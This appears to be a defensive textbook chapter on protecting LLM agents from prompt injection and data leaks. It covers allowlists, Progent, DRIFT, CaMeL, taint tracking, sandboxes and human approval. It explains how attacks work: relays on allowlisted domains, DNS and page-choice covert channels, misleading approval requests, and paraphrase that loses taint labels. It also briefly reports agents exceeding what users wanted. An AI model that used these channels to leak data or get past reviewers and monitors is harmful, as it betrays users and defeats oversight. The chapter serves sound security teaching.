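*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an allowlist failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot's answer page blocked images from unapproved domains but approved a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it. A separate filter for removing outside links also missed one way of writing them. An attacker who emailed the victim could have obtained private material from the messages and files available to Copilot, without the user clicking anything. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed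 it on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported another relay on Copilot's allowlist. The answer page in Copilot's enterprise search allowed requests to Bing, whose image search used Microsoft's servers to fetch outside addresses. Copilot also neutralised images only after it had finished writing the answer, when the browser had already requested them. One click on a link could have exposed emails, login codes, meeting details and company files. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too. Varonis advises companies to check their allowlists for domains that fetch addresses supplied by users, and to clean an answer before the browser displays any of it.

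An allowlist can work exactly as written and still let data leak if an approved domain changes owner. Salesforce's Agentforce, which reads sales enquiries from public web forms, still allowed images from a domain that Salesforce had let expire. Willison recounts that researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and showed that they could receive customers' contact details there. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak.

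The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and then stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside a list of trusted ones. According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, the current version replaces every unlisted address with "[URL_REDACTED]" before the browser displays the answer. This covers images, links and styling, but not the agent's tool calls. Neither fix would catch another trusted domain expiring, so each entry on such a list needs a person responsible for it and a review date.

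**Shared services.** Anyone can open an account on a large document or code-hosting site, so approving the site also approves strangers' pages. PromptArmor advises against broad entries for such sites and recommends blocking images from trusted domains that don't need to supply them. Yet Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses all of docs.google.com as its example entry. Strangers who publish a document there can't read Google's logs, so a plain request for the document may reveal nothing to them. The danger comes from any feature that shows account owners what visitors entered.

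### Checking the exact address

OpenAI considers domain lists too loose because of redirects, and too strict because people visit far more sites than a list can hold. If warnings are frequent, users learn to click through them. Its alternative is to ask whether this exact address was already public:

1. A crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, collects addresses from the public web.
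2. When the agent is about to load an address, the program looks for it in that collection.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
4. If it isn't, the program tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning with the full address.

The check works because the crawler would never have encountered an attacker's address with a customer's name added to it. OpenAI also applies the check to navigation in its Atlas browser and to its research agent.

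Private data can still affect which public address the agent chooses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, from a security researcher's blog, points out that 36 indexed pages on one site are enough to stand for the letters and digits. The attacker then reads the secret from the order of the visits. OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its technical paper. If the attacker has N indexed pages and the agent makes k requests in a known order, the requests can convey at most

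k × log₂ N bits.

With 1,000 pages, each request conveys about 10 bits. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, so two requests reveal it. An access key of 40 random letters and digits has about 207 bits and would take 21 requests. A limit on how many pages an agent may load from one site would therefore protect the key but not the code.

The blog Embrace The Red suggests refusing to load the same address twice in a session, or caching the first response for a few minutes. Either would interfere with an attack that needs to repeat a character, but an attacker could avoid repeats by using a site with more pages. The blog also notes that browsers cache pages and that requests can arrive out of order, which already makes the attack less reliable.

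The check has other limits. As Embrace The Red understands it, ChatGPT treats any address the user types as safe for that conversation, so an attacker can bypass the check by tricking the user into pasting a link. The check also works only in products that call it, and an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. An agent that works mainly with a company's internal pages would need a separate list, because those pages aren't on the public web.

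### Limits on sites for one task

A browser agent can act on sites where the user is already logged in, so an injection on one site might cause the agent to read another. The same-origin policy normally stops a page from reading content from a different origin (a combination of protocol, host name and port). *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), a University of Washington study of seven such browsers, found that their restrictions differ widely. In the least restrictive ones, a successful injection could bypass the policy and steal content from other sites.

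*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google gives each task two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from origins in the first set, and may read, click and type on pages from those in the second. A gating function that isn't exposed to untrusted web content decides whether a proposed origin is relevant to the task. If an advertisement on a page comes from an origin outside the sets, the browser doesn't show it to the model.

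Suppose a user asks the agent to compare prices at two shops and order from the cheaper one. The agent can read both shops' sites, but the allowlist excludes the user's bank and webmail because the task doesn't need them, so an injection in a product review can't make the agent open them. Even if the agent has read something private, it can type that information only into sites where the task allows it to act.

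An agent that is allowed to read a site can still send it a URL. Chrome therefore also uses a fixed rule to restrict URLs written by the model to known public ones. This is similar to OpenAI's check and presumably lets the same small amount of information leak through the choice of page.

A site can be relevant to a task and still be malicious. A fake shop is relevant to a search for shops, so the gating function could correctly admit it, and the agent could then give it the user's delivery address. If the agent is allowed to write to a shop's site and the shop publishes reviews, an injection could make the agent post private data in a review. Narrower permissions for particular forms would help, but someone has to write them for each site.

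The first version of this system was also simpler than the full design. Parker wrote in December 2025 that it tracked only the origins the agent could act on, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

Checking tool calls isn't enough for coding agents, because they write and run programs. The enforcement point can inspect a command to run a project's tests, but it can't detect that one of those tests opens a connection to another machine. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing the limits in the operating system, with tools such as Seatbelt on macOS, so that they apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

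NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory:

- The sandbox blocks network connections except to known destinations.
- It blocks writing to files outside the project's folder.
- It blocks writing to the agent's configuration files, including those inside the project's folder.

The rules about which files an agent can edit also protect the network. Configuration files for common tools can contain network addresses, so an agent that edits one could redirect data the next time the user runs the tool outside the sandbox. Other files contain commands that the coding program runs automatically, often outside the sandbox.

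Looking up a site's name can leak data too. Before a program connects to a site, it sends a query to the domain name system (DNS) for the site's numerical address, and the query reaches a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data placed in the name being looked up, even if the sandbox blocks the connection that would follow. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted resolvers, the servers that handle these queries. The resolver also has to refuse names that aren't on the allowlist, since an ordinary resolver would pass the query on. Alternatively, the sandbox can block lookups and leave them to a proxy, which checks the name first. Lan and colleagues tested only web requests, so their result for domain allowlists doesn't cover DNS lookups.

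Shared services are a particular problem for coding agents, which usually need to reach a code-hosting site. A domain allowlist can't distinguish the company's repository from a stranger's on the same site. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and having a separate broker supply short-lived ones for the task. A proxy could also attach the company's credential to each request and reject requests that carry any other credential, which would stop the agent from uploading code through an attacker's account.

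Some attacks escape the sandbox. Many sandboxes share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine. NVIDIA recommends running the agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel. Many products sandbox only command-line tools, leaving out the programs that start MCP servers or respond to events. A lab can test for this gap by having each of these components try to contact a blocked address.

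### A destination list for the support agent

The support agent's staff mostly need the shop's own pages and the courier's tracking pages. The fetch tool's rule could look like this:

```
HOSTS = "www.shop.example", "help.shop.example",
        "tracking.courier.example"

address_allowed(url):
    parts = parse(url)
    require: parts.protocol is "https"
    require: parts.port is 443
    require: parts has no user name or password
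    require: parts.host equals one of HOSTS

fetch_page(url):
    repeat up to 4 times:
        require: address_allowed(url)
        reply = request(url), without following redirects
        if reply is not a redirect: return reply
        url = full address of the redirect
    refuse
```

The program splits the address into its parts because comparing raw text would repeat the mistake made with file paths. An address that begins with "https://www.shop.example" may continue with ".attacker.example" and lead to a different site. A careless comparison can also mishandle ports and user names.

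This list would block the original hostile page, but an attacker could plant the same instruction in a customer review on the shop's site. Students can test what that instruction could still achieve by setting up a harmless web server to stand in for the attacker's, putting a fake secret in the agent's context, and trying each channel in turn. They can detect an attack by checking the server's log for requests. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, Lan and colleagues recorded no requests to their attacker's server, so any request there was a reliable sign of an attack.

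| Channel | After adding the list | Further repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a page from the attacker's site | Closed | None |
| Redirect from an approved page | Closed | None |
| Approved site that fetches other addresses | Open | Remove the site or permit only exact pages |
| Public form or comment on an approved site | Open if an address alone can submit it | Permit only exact pages |
| Image in the agent's answer | Open | Remove outside images before display, and restrict image domains |
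| Link in the answer | Open if the user clicks | Remove unlisted addresses |
| Preview of that link in a chat app | Open | Turn off previews |
| Outside image in an email to the billing department | Open if the mail program loads it | Send plain text and remove unlisted addresses |
| Connection made by another tool | Open | Enforce the list in a proxy or sandbox |
| DNS lookup by another tool | Open | Refuse lookups of unlisted names |

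The email is easy to overlook because its recipient is on the approved list. But the billing department's mail program would request the image from the attacker's server, and that request would bypass both the recipient check and the fetch tool's list.

Allowing only exact pages closes several of these channels and is practical for a shop with a few hundred help pages. The program can give the model a list of page titles and look up the address of the one it selects, so the model never writes an address. For tracking pages, the program can insert a parcel number from the order database.

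The list also prevents staff from getting summaries of pages on unlisted domains. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* considers domain lists impractical for general research tools for this reason. If staff need the open web, the developer can run those summaries in a separate agent that has no access to customer data or the other three tools. An injection there could still produce a false summary, but the agent would have no customer records to put in an address.

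## Rules written for each task, and human approval

The support agent's allowlists have to cover everything its users might ask for. Staff sometimes write to the billing department, so the agent is always allowed to email billing, even when someone has asked only for a summary of a help page. If a customer review on that page contains a planted refund request, the agent can forward it to billing without breaking a rule. Removing billing from the list would prevent this but also block legitimate messages. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progent* that a single policy can't allow every task and still block attacks, so their system writes a new policy for each request.

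### How Progent writes and enforces a policy

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. A condition can compare values, look for a value in a list, or match an argument against a regular expression.

Suppose a member of staff asks the support agent to summarise the shop's returns page and send the summary to the returns department. Progent might produce this policy:

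```
allow fetch_page when url == "https://help.shop.example/returns"
allow send_mail  when to  == "returns@shop.example"
```

The policy has no rule for reading files or querying the database, so the agent can do neither during this task. It can't email billing either. Progent creates, enforces and updates the policy in these steps:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, the program gives a language model the user's request and the list of tools. The model drops the tools that the task doesn't need and writes conditions for the rest.
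2. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code finds the rules for that tool and tests the "forbid" rules first. The first rule whose conditions match decides the outcome. If no rule matches, the code blocks the call.
3. After blocking a call, the program can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. By default it returns a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task.
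4. After each tool call, a model decides whether the result might require a change to the policy. It receives the request and the call but not the result, so hostile text in that result can't sway this decision.
5. If a change might be necessary, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
6. A solver compares the two policies. The program applies the new one immediately if it only removes permissions, and otherwise asks for approval.

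The solver is a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

To test this, the solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If the new policy replaced the returns department with billing, the agent could still email only one address, but the solver would classify the change as an expansion because the agent could not email billing before. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "monotonic confinement", meaning that without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink.

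The returns page might mention that electrical goods have their own page. The model would then propose a rule for fetching that page, an expansion the task needs. The planted review might lead the same model to propose a rule for emailing billing. The solver detects both expansions but can't determine which one the user would want. Someone has to configure the approver to accept every expansion, deny every expansion, apply a rule for each tool, or ask a person.

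Narrowing permissions can't give an attacker new powers, though a hostile page could still lead the model to remove a permission that the task needs. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that only change the agent's written answer and attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, which would include hostile text in the body of the permitted email.

Developers can also add fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these first and uses the task's policy only if no fixed rule decides the call. The support agent's recipient list should therefore become a fixed rule that forbids email to any address not on the list. If the developer instead wrote a fixed rule allowing email to billing, Progent would accept email to billing during any task. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never permits more than the fixed rules do. Under their algorithm, however, a task's policy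 can allow a call that no fixed rule mentions, so a call is sure to be blocked in every task only if a fixed rule forbids it.

### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in utility. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Rules that the researchers wrote by hand stopped these attacks too.

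In these tests, the researchers accepted every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The main results therefore reflect how well GPT-4o writes rules, not the solver's guarantee. GPT-4o's first draft accounts for most of the drop in successful attacks. With that draft fixed for the whole task, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to 2.5%.

Denying all expansions was slightly more secure than accepting them. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. However, the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never, for example, let the agent send money to just anyone.

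### DRIFT's planned sequence of calls

Progent's policy is a set of permitted calls, which the agent can make in any order. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the order. Before the agent reads outside text, a planning model turns the request into the shortest sequence of calls that should complete it. The model also writes a checklist for each call, giving the arguments it needs and where their values should come from. For the summary task, the plan would be to fetch the returns page and then send the returns department an email whose body is based on that page.

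The checklist matters when the attacker needs the same tool as the user. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London and an attacker injects a request for one from London to New York, the sequence of tools is the same, but the attacker's cities don't match the checklist.

When the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT classifies the new call by whether it only reads data, changes data, or affects third parties, as sending an email does. It accepts calls that only read data. For the other two types, a second model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. If not, DRIFT asks the user. The researchers counted these cases as refusals in their tests. A third model looks for instructions in each tool result that conflict with the request, and a separate program removes them before they enter the agent's memory.

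Allowing every read would be risky for the support agent, because a planted instruction could get it to read a customer file, and a later check would then have to stop the data from getting out. The page-fetching tool would need to count as one that sends data, because a web address can contain data. The same problem affects Progent's AgentDojo tests, where a fixed rule allowed read-only tools that the researchers considered harmless.

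Li and colleagues added DRIFT's parts one at a time to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo:

| Defence | Clean utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that a second model can extend | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Extendable plan and removal of instructions | 57.3% | 1.4% |
| Removal of instructions only | 61.5% | 9.0% |

A fixed plan stops most attacks but reduces the agent's clean utility by a third, mainly on tasks that need three or more calls. Letting a model extend the plan restores most of the lost utility but more than doubles the attack success rate. Removing instructions from tool results then lowers the rate again. The full system uses nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

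Li and colleagues also ran Progent with GPT-4o-mini and measured attack success rates of 9.4% on AgentDojo and 15.8% on ASB, much higher than its designers reported with GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini probably writes weaker rules, although the two teams' set-ups may have differed in other ways. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, every defence Li's team tried, including DRIFT, did badly. Most either let many attacks through or blocked much of the ordinary work.

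### When the rule-writing model is misled

Both systems rely on a language model to decide what the agent may do. Progent's first draft of the policy is safe from injected text, but the user's request may be too vague to limit much. For example, "Deal with this email" specifies no tool or recipient. If the model responds with a rule that lets the agent email anyone, monotonic confinement does not block an email to the attacker, because the policy already allowed it.

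Later changes to the rules are more exposed to injection, because the model that drafts them must read tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in those results may lead Progent to relax its rules. Progent's solver turns such a change into a request for approval, which helps only if the approver rejects it. DRIFT has no equivalent check, so when its second model wrongly decides that a call fits the request, the call runs.

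In both teams' own tests, injections aimed at the models inside the defence raised attack success only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent also remained effective on a smaller model. They note that a policy written by a model is hard to reconcile with the old security requirement that the code enforcing access be small enough to verify. An engineer can verify Progent's rule checker once, but the rules change with every request.

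### Checking a record that the attacker can't edit

In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shaoib and colleagues (2026) tested a check that takes its permissions from an existing approval record. Their agents help run computer networks. Each agent receives an operator's task and a piece of outside text, such as a support ticket, log or chat message, and proposes one tool call. The most dangerous of the six simulated tools changes a network device's configuration.

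The benchmark has 130 scenarios: 40 ordinary tasks, 40 obvious attacks, 40 subtler attacks, and 10 configuration changes with genuine approval. A subtle attack might include a claim that a manager has approved a change or that an emergency requires it. The policy gate ignores such claims and looks up the change in a trusted record. It allows the change only if the change has approval, the maintenance period is active, the request has an identifier, and the tool, device and new configuration all match the record. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action, such as fetching logs.

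Shayoni and colleagues ran the scenarios on three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 240 attacks for each defence:

| Defence | Attacks ending in an unsafe action | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
| Instructions repeated after the outside text | 21.7% | not tested |
| Outside text marked as untrusted | 18.3% | not tested |
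| Second model as judge | 10.0% | not tested |
| Configuration tool always blocked | 5.0% | 0% |
| Policy gate | 0% | 100% |

The judge was a second call to the agent's own model. It received the task and the proposed tool call but not the outside text, so the injection couldn't reach it directly. It didn't receive the approval record either, so it couldn't check whether an approval existed. It let through 15% of the subtler attacks and 5% of the obvious ones. Its reliability also depended heavily on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B, 28.8% of attacks succeeded, while none did with Llama 3.1-8B.

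Blocking the configuration tool entirely prevented every approved change, yet 12 attacks still succeeded, all of which got the agent to expose the network's layout. A test containing only attacks would have ranked this block second.

Any correctly written gate would have matched this one's perfect score by refusing every configuration change, because no attack scenario had a genuine approval and the attacker couldn't edit the record. In a separate test of the code, the gate allowed 10 valid changes and blocked 90 with errors such as the wrong device or an expired maintenance period. It would make wrong decisions if the record were inaccurate or out of date.

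The same method would suit refunds at the shop. The agent could request a refund, and the program would check the order number and amount against a refund that staff had already approved in the returns system. A false claim of approval planted in a review wouldn't pass this check, because it couldn't add an approval to that system.

### Human approval as a third verdict

When no such record exists, the enforcement point can hold a call and ask a person to decide. Stevens (2026), in *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, describes a support agent whose policy check returns "allow", "confirm" or "deny". The result depends partly on whether the session has read untrusted content or sensitive data, which is a simple use of taint. Stevens concludes that replies without customer data can go out once an employee approves them. For replies that contain account data, the agent only writes a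 draft, and an employee sends it.

Human approval should come after the automatic checks. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish between whether policy permits an effect and whether a person has accepted "this exact effect". An agent that isn't allowed to publish grades shouldn't be able to get permission by asking a busy teacher to click a button. For irreversible actions such as deleting data, the slides call for two people or a special emergency procedure.

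### What the person must see

An approval request can be misleading if the agent writes its own description of the call. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which an attacker-controlled agent describes a harmful command as routine or pads the request until the dangerous part scrolls out of view. The command that runs is then different from what the person thought they were approving.

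Weng's remedy is to have trusted code build the approval request from the actual tool call. For an email, the code would show every recipient, the subject, the full body and any attachments. The agent's explanation can appear beside these details if the display labels it as unverified. The agent must not be able to draw over the request or answer it.

This works well for emails and payments, because a person can understand their fields. Shell commands are harder to understand because they can contain encoded text that obscures their effect, or run a script whose contents don't appear in the command. Weng's prototype decodes common forms of obfuscation, reads the scripts that a command refers to, and labels as "uninspectable" anything it still can't interpret.

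Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 commands that abuse ordinary Unix tools. It flagged 90% and let the other 10% through without asking anyone, always because the command used a tool on its trusted list. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87% of commands as uninspectable. Shortening the trusted list would stop more abuse but interrupt people even more often. The figures cover only the analysis of commands, because the prototype doesn't intercept a real agent's calls or provide a protected display.

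### Binding the approval to one call

Even an accurate request fails if the call can change afterwards. The agent might ask to email the returns department, receive approval, and then submit the same message with another recipient. A program can prevent this in four steps:

1. It makes a fixed copy of the proposed call and displays that copy.
2. It computes a hash of the copy together with the user, the task and a random number that it will accept only once.
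3. If the person agrees, it stores the hash with an expiry time.
4. Just before running the tool, it recomputes the hash from the call it is about to run. It refuses the call if the hash has changed, or if the approval has expired or already served its purpose.

Stevens uses one hash to tie each approval to the employee, the task, the support ticket and the exact arguments, including recipients. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet protocol, adds a named approver's signature so that an auditor can later establish who approved which action.

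The hash has to cover everything that determines what the action does. If the agent asks to run a script, a hash of the command alone would still match after someone had rewritten the script, so the program should also hash the script's contents. For an email, it should hash the contents of any attachments as well as their names.

### Why requests become routine

Programmers who use coding agents may see dozens of approval requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Because most requests are harmless, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they do refuse requests that describe a whole piece of work.

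Anthropic measured attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replacing one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them.

The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own files might be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to support making the classifier the default. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because they were just as low at the start.

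People also turn off approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python command, which means they allow almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent requests had led a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI to create the kind of broad permission that approval was meant to prevent.

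### Asking less often

Both companies now let most actions run without asking the user and send most of the rest to a model for review. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. A classifier checks other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so the agent's arguments and text from hostile web pages don't reach it directly.

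The classifier first makes a quick decision, then reasons at length about anything it flags. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second stage cut false positives on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%. The complete system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

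After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control back to a person. If nobody is there to answer, the program stops.

OpenAI's Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox and has a separate agent review requests to go outside it. The reviewer doesn't loosen the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

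| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, a person would have received 720 requests instead of three. The sandbox makes this reduction possible by letting more than nine in ten actions run without anyone judging them.

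A model that approves tool calls can be misled, like the judge in NetInjectBench. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers tricked the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't present the reviewer as a guarantee. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, OpenAI's reviewer reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

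For the support agent, code can allow or block most tool calls without a person or a second model. Asking a person for approval makes sense when the agent tries to send billing an email that the user didn't mention, since the address is legitimate but the purpose is uncertain.

A lab should test the approval step as well as the rules. An instructor can change a recipient after approval and check that the program refuses to send the message, or leave a request unanswered and check that the call never runs. The instructor can also put one harmful stub call among 50 ordinary requests and record whether the participant reviewing them refuses it. The instructor can then repeat the exercise with only the few requests that code couldn't decide, to see whether asking less often improves the participant's judgement.

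## Rules that follow where data came from

A recipient list or a rule written for one task checks the value in a tool call, but the value doesn't show where the agent got it. Suppose an employee asks the support agent to email the courier about a lost parcel. The courier's address might come from the request, the customer database or a web page that strangers can edit, and it would look the same in the tool call.

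Taint tracking records where data came from. The program labels data by source, carries the label through each step, and refuses any call that sends, pays, changes or deletes something if the call depends on untrusted data.

### The rule with two levels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two integrity levels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. They write T ⊑ U, meaning that trusted data may mix into untrusted data but untrusted data can't become trusted by mixing. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels, and the result is U if either label is U:

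T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

A value computed from v₁, …, vₙ gets the combined label

ℓ(v₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(vₙ).

A tool call has one more label, ℓ_f, which covers everything the model had read when it chose the call. A consequential call with arguments a₁, …, aₙ may run only if

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = T.

Narisetty and colleagues trace this idea to Biba's 1977 integrity model, in which a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that data's level and may no longer change anything above it.

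In the running example, the user's request is trusted and the hostile web page is not:

| Event | Label of the model's context | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a summary of the page | T | – |
| Model proposes fetching the page | T | Runs |
| Page text arrives | U | – |
| Model proposes reading the customer file | U | Runs, because it only reads |
| Model proposes mailing the file to the outsider | U | Refused |

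The rule would also keep a planted refund request from reaching billing, which the recipient list allows.

The rule also blocks emails that the user wants. If the user asks the agent to summarise the page and send the summary to the returns department, the model has already read the page when it proposes the email, so the rule blocks it. Costa and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Enforcing their policies on an ordinary agent cut clean utility from 98.8% to 37.5% in the banking setting and from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack setting.

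### Why matching text loses the label

A language model can restate anything it reads, so a developer can't safely recover that utility by tainting only the arguments that contain phrases from untrusted sources. If the page describes an email address in words, the model can write the address out, and a program searching the argument for text from the page will find nothing because the address never appeared there.

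*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to lose track of where data came from. In the first, a web page gets a research agent to paraphrase a confidential patient note in a memo, so no phrase from the note survives. In the second, untrusted text influences which tool the agent calls, which can happen without any of that text appearing in the arguments. In the third, the agent saves a document to its memory and uses it in a report three days later. By then, the label recording the document's source is gone unless the program saved it with the document.

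NeuroTaint compares meanings instead of words. It also tests whether the agent would still have made the call if the suspect text had been neutral. On 400 scenarios that its developers built, it found 93.5% of the flows from untrusted sources to sensitive tools, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. It analyses logs after the run, so it can help an investigator but can't stop the agent from sending an email.

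Costa and colleagues' rule makes the safe assumption that everything a model writes depends on everything it has read, so one hostile page taints the rest of the run. To keep the agent useful under that assumption, a designer has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

### CaMeL: a program written before anyone reads the page

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. One has the tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others presented in 2025, builds on this design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

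1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables that the planning model never reads.
3. When the program needs to understand untrusted text, it passes the text to the second model, which returns an answer in the format requested.
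4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each call, it checks this record against a policy.

Suppose a member of staff asks the support agent to send the returns department a summary of the returns page, and to ask the courier named on that page to check it. The planning model might write this:

```
page    = fetch_page("https://help.shop.example/returns")
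summary = ask_reader("Summarise this page", page)
send_mail(to="returns@shop.example",
          subject="Returns page", body=summary)

courier = ask_reader("Find the courier's email address", page)
send_mail(to=courier, subject="Returns page",
          body="Please check the details on this page.")
```

An instruction planted on the page can't add a third email, because the planning model finished the program before the interpreter fetched the page. But it can still get the reading model to return the attacker's address in place of the courier's, and the original two-model design would send the email to that address. Willison learned of this flaw from CaMeL's designers.

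In CaMeL, the variable `courier` inherits the untrusted label of `page`. A policy can accept untrusted text in the body of an email but require a trusted recipient:

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ(to) = T.

The first email then goes out, and the interpreter blocks the second or asks the user to approve it.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a task can fail after most of the work is done. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as one that sends an email to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planning model, which rewrites the program. The check can reject safe programs because it doesn't work out how many times each loop will run.

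### What CaMeL achieves and costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that a task can take more than ten seconds longer when the reading model has to read ten emails. It recommends reusing programs for repeated requests and extracting structured data with ordinary parsers. Together, these changes cut tokens and delay by up to half in the paper's tests.

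CaMeL's loss of only seven percentage points doesn't carry over to less predictable work. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks often require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models they tried. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that even on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a rival design completed about twice as many as CaMeL when both enforced policies. CaMeL suits routine jobs whose steps a planner can write down in advance.

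Even with CaMeL, prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved", according to a passage from the paper that Willison quotes. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and frequent approval requests tire them.

### Side channels

CaMeL's designers also found ways to leak data that its labels don't catch. These are side channels, which reveal data through how a program behaves, even if the program never sends the data itself. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the designers demonstrated two side channels and discussed a third, based on timing, which their implementation mitigates.

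In one of the demonstrated channels, a program's actions depend indirectly on private data. Suppose a program fetches one web page if a customer is behind on payments and a different page otherwise. Neither address contains private data, but anyone who can read the website's log learns whether the customer is behind. In the other channel, an attacker arranges for the program to fail only when a private value meets some condition, then watches whether it keeps running.

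Branches can also let untrusted text trigger an action. Suppose the program emails billing to stop a payment if the reading model classifies a web page as reporting fraud. The planner wrote the recipient and the message, so both are trusted, but whoever wrote the page controls whether the email is sent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that labels which follow data but not control flow are not enough for every program. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by treating calls inside a branch as dependent on the data that selected the branch, but this makes more legitimate calls count as untrusted.

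### FIDES: who may read the data

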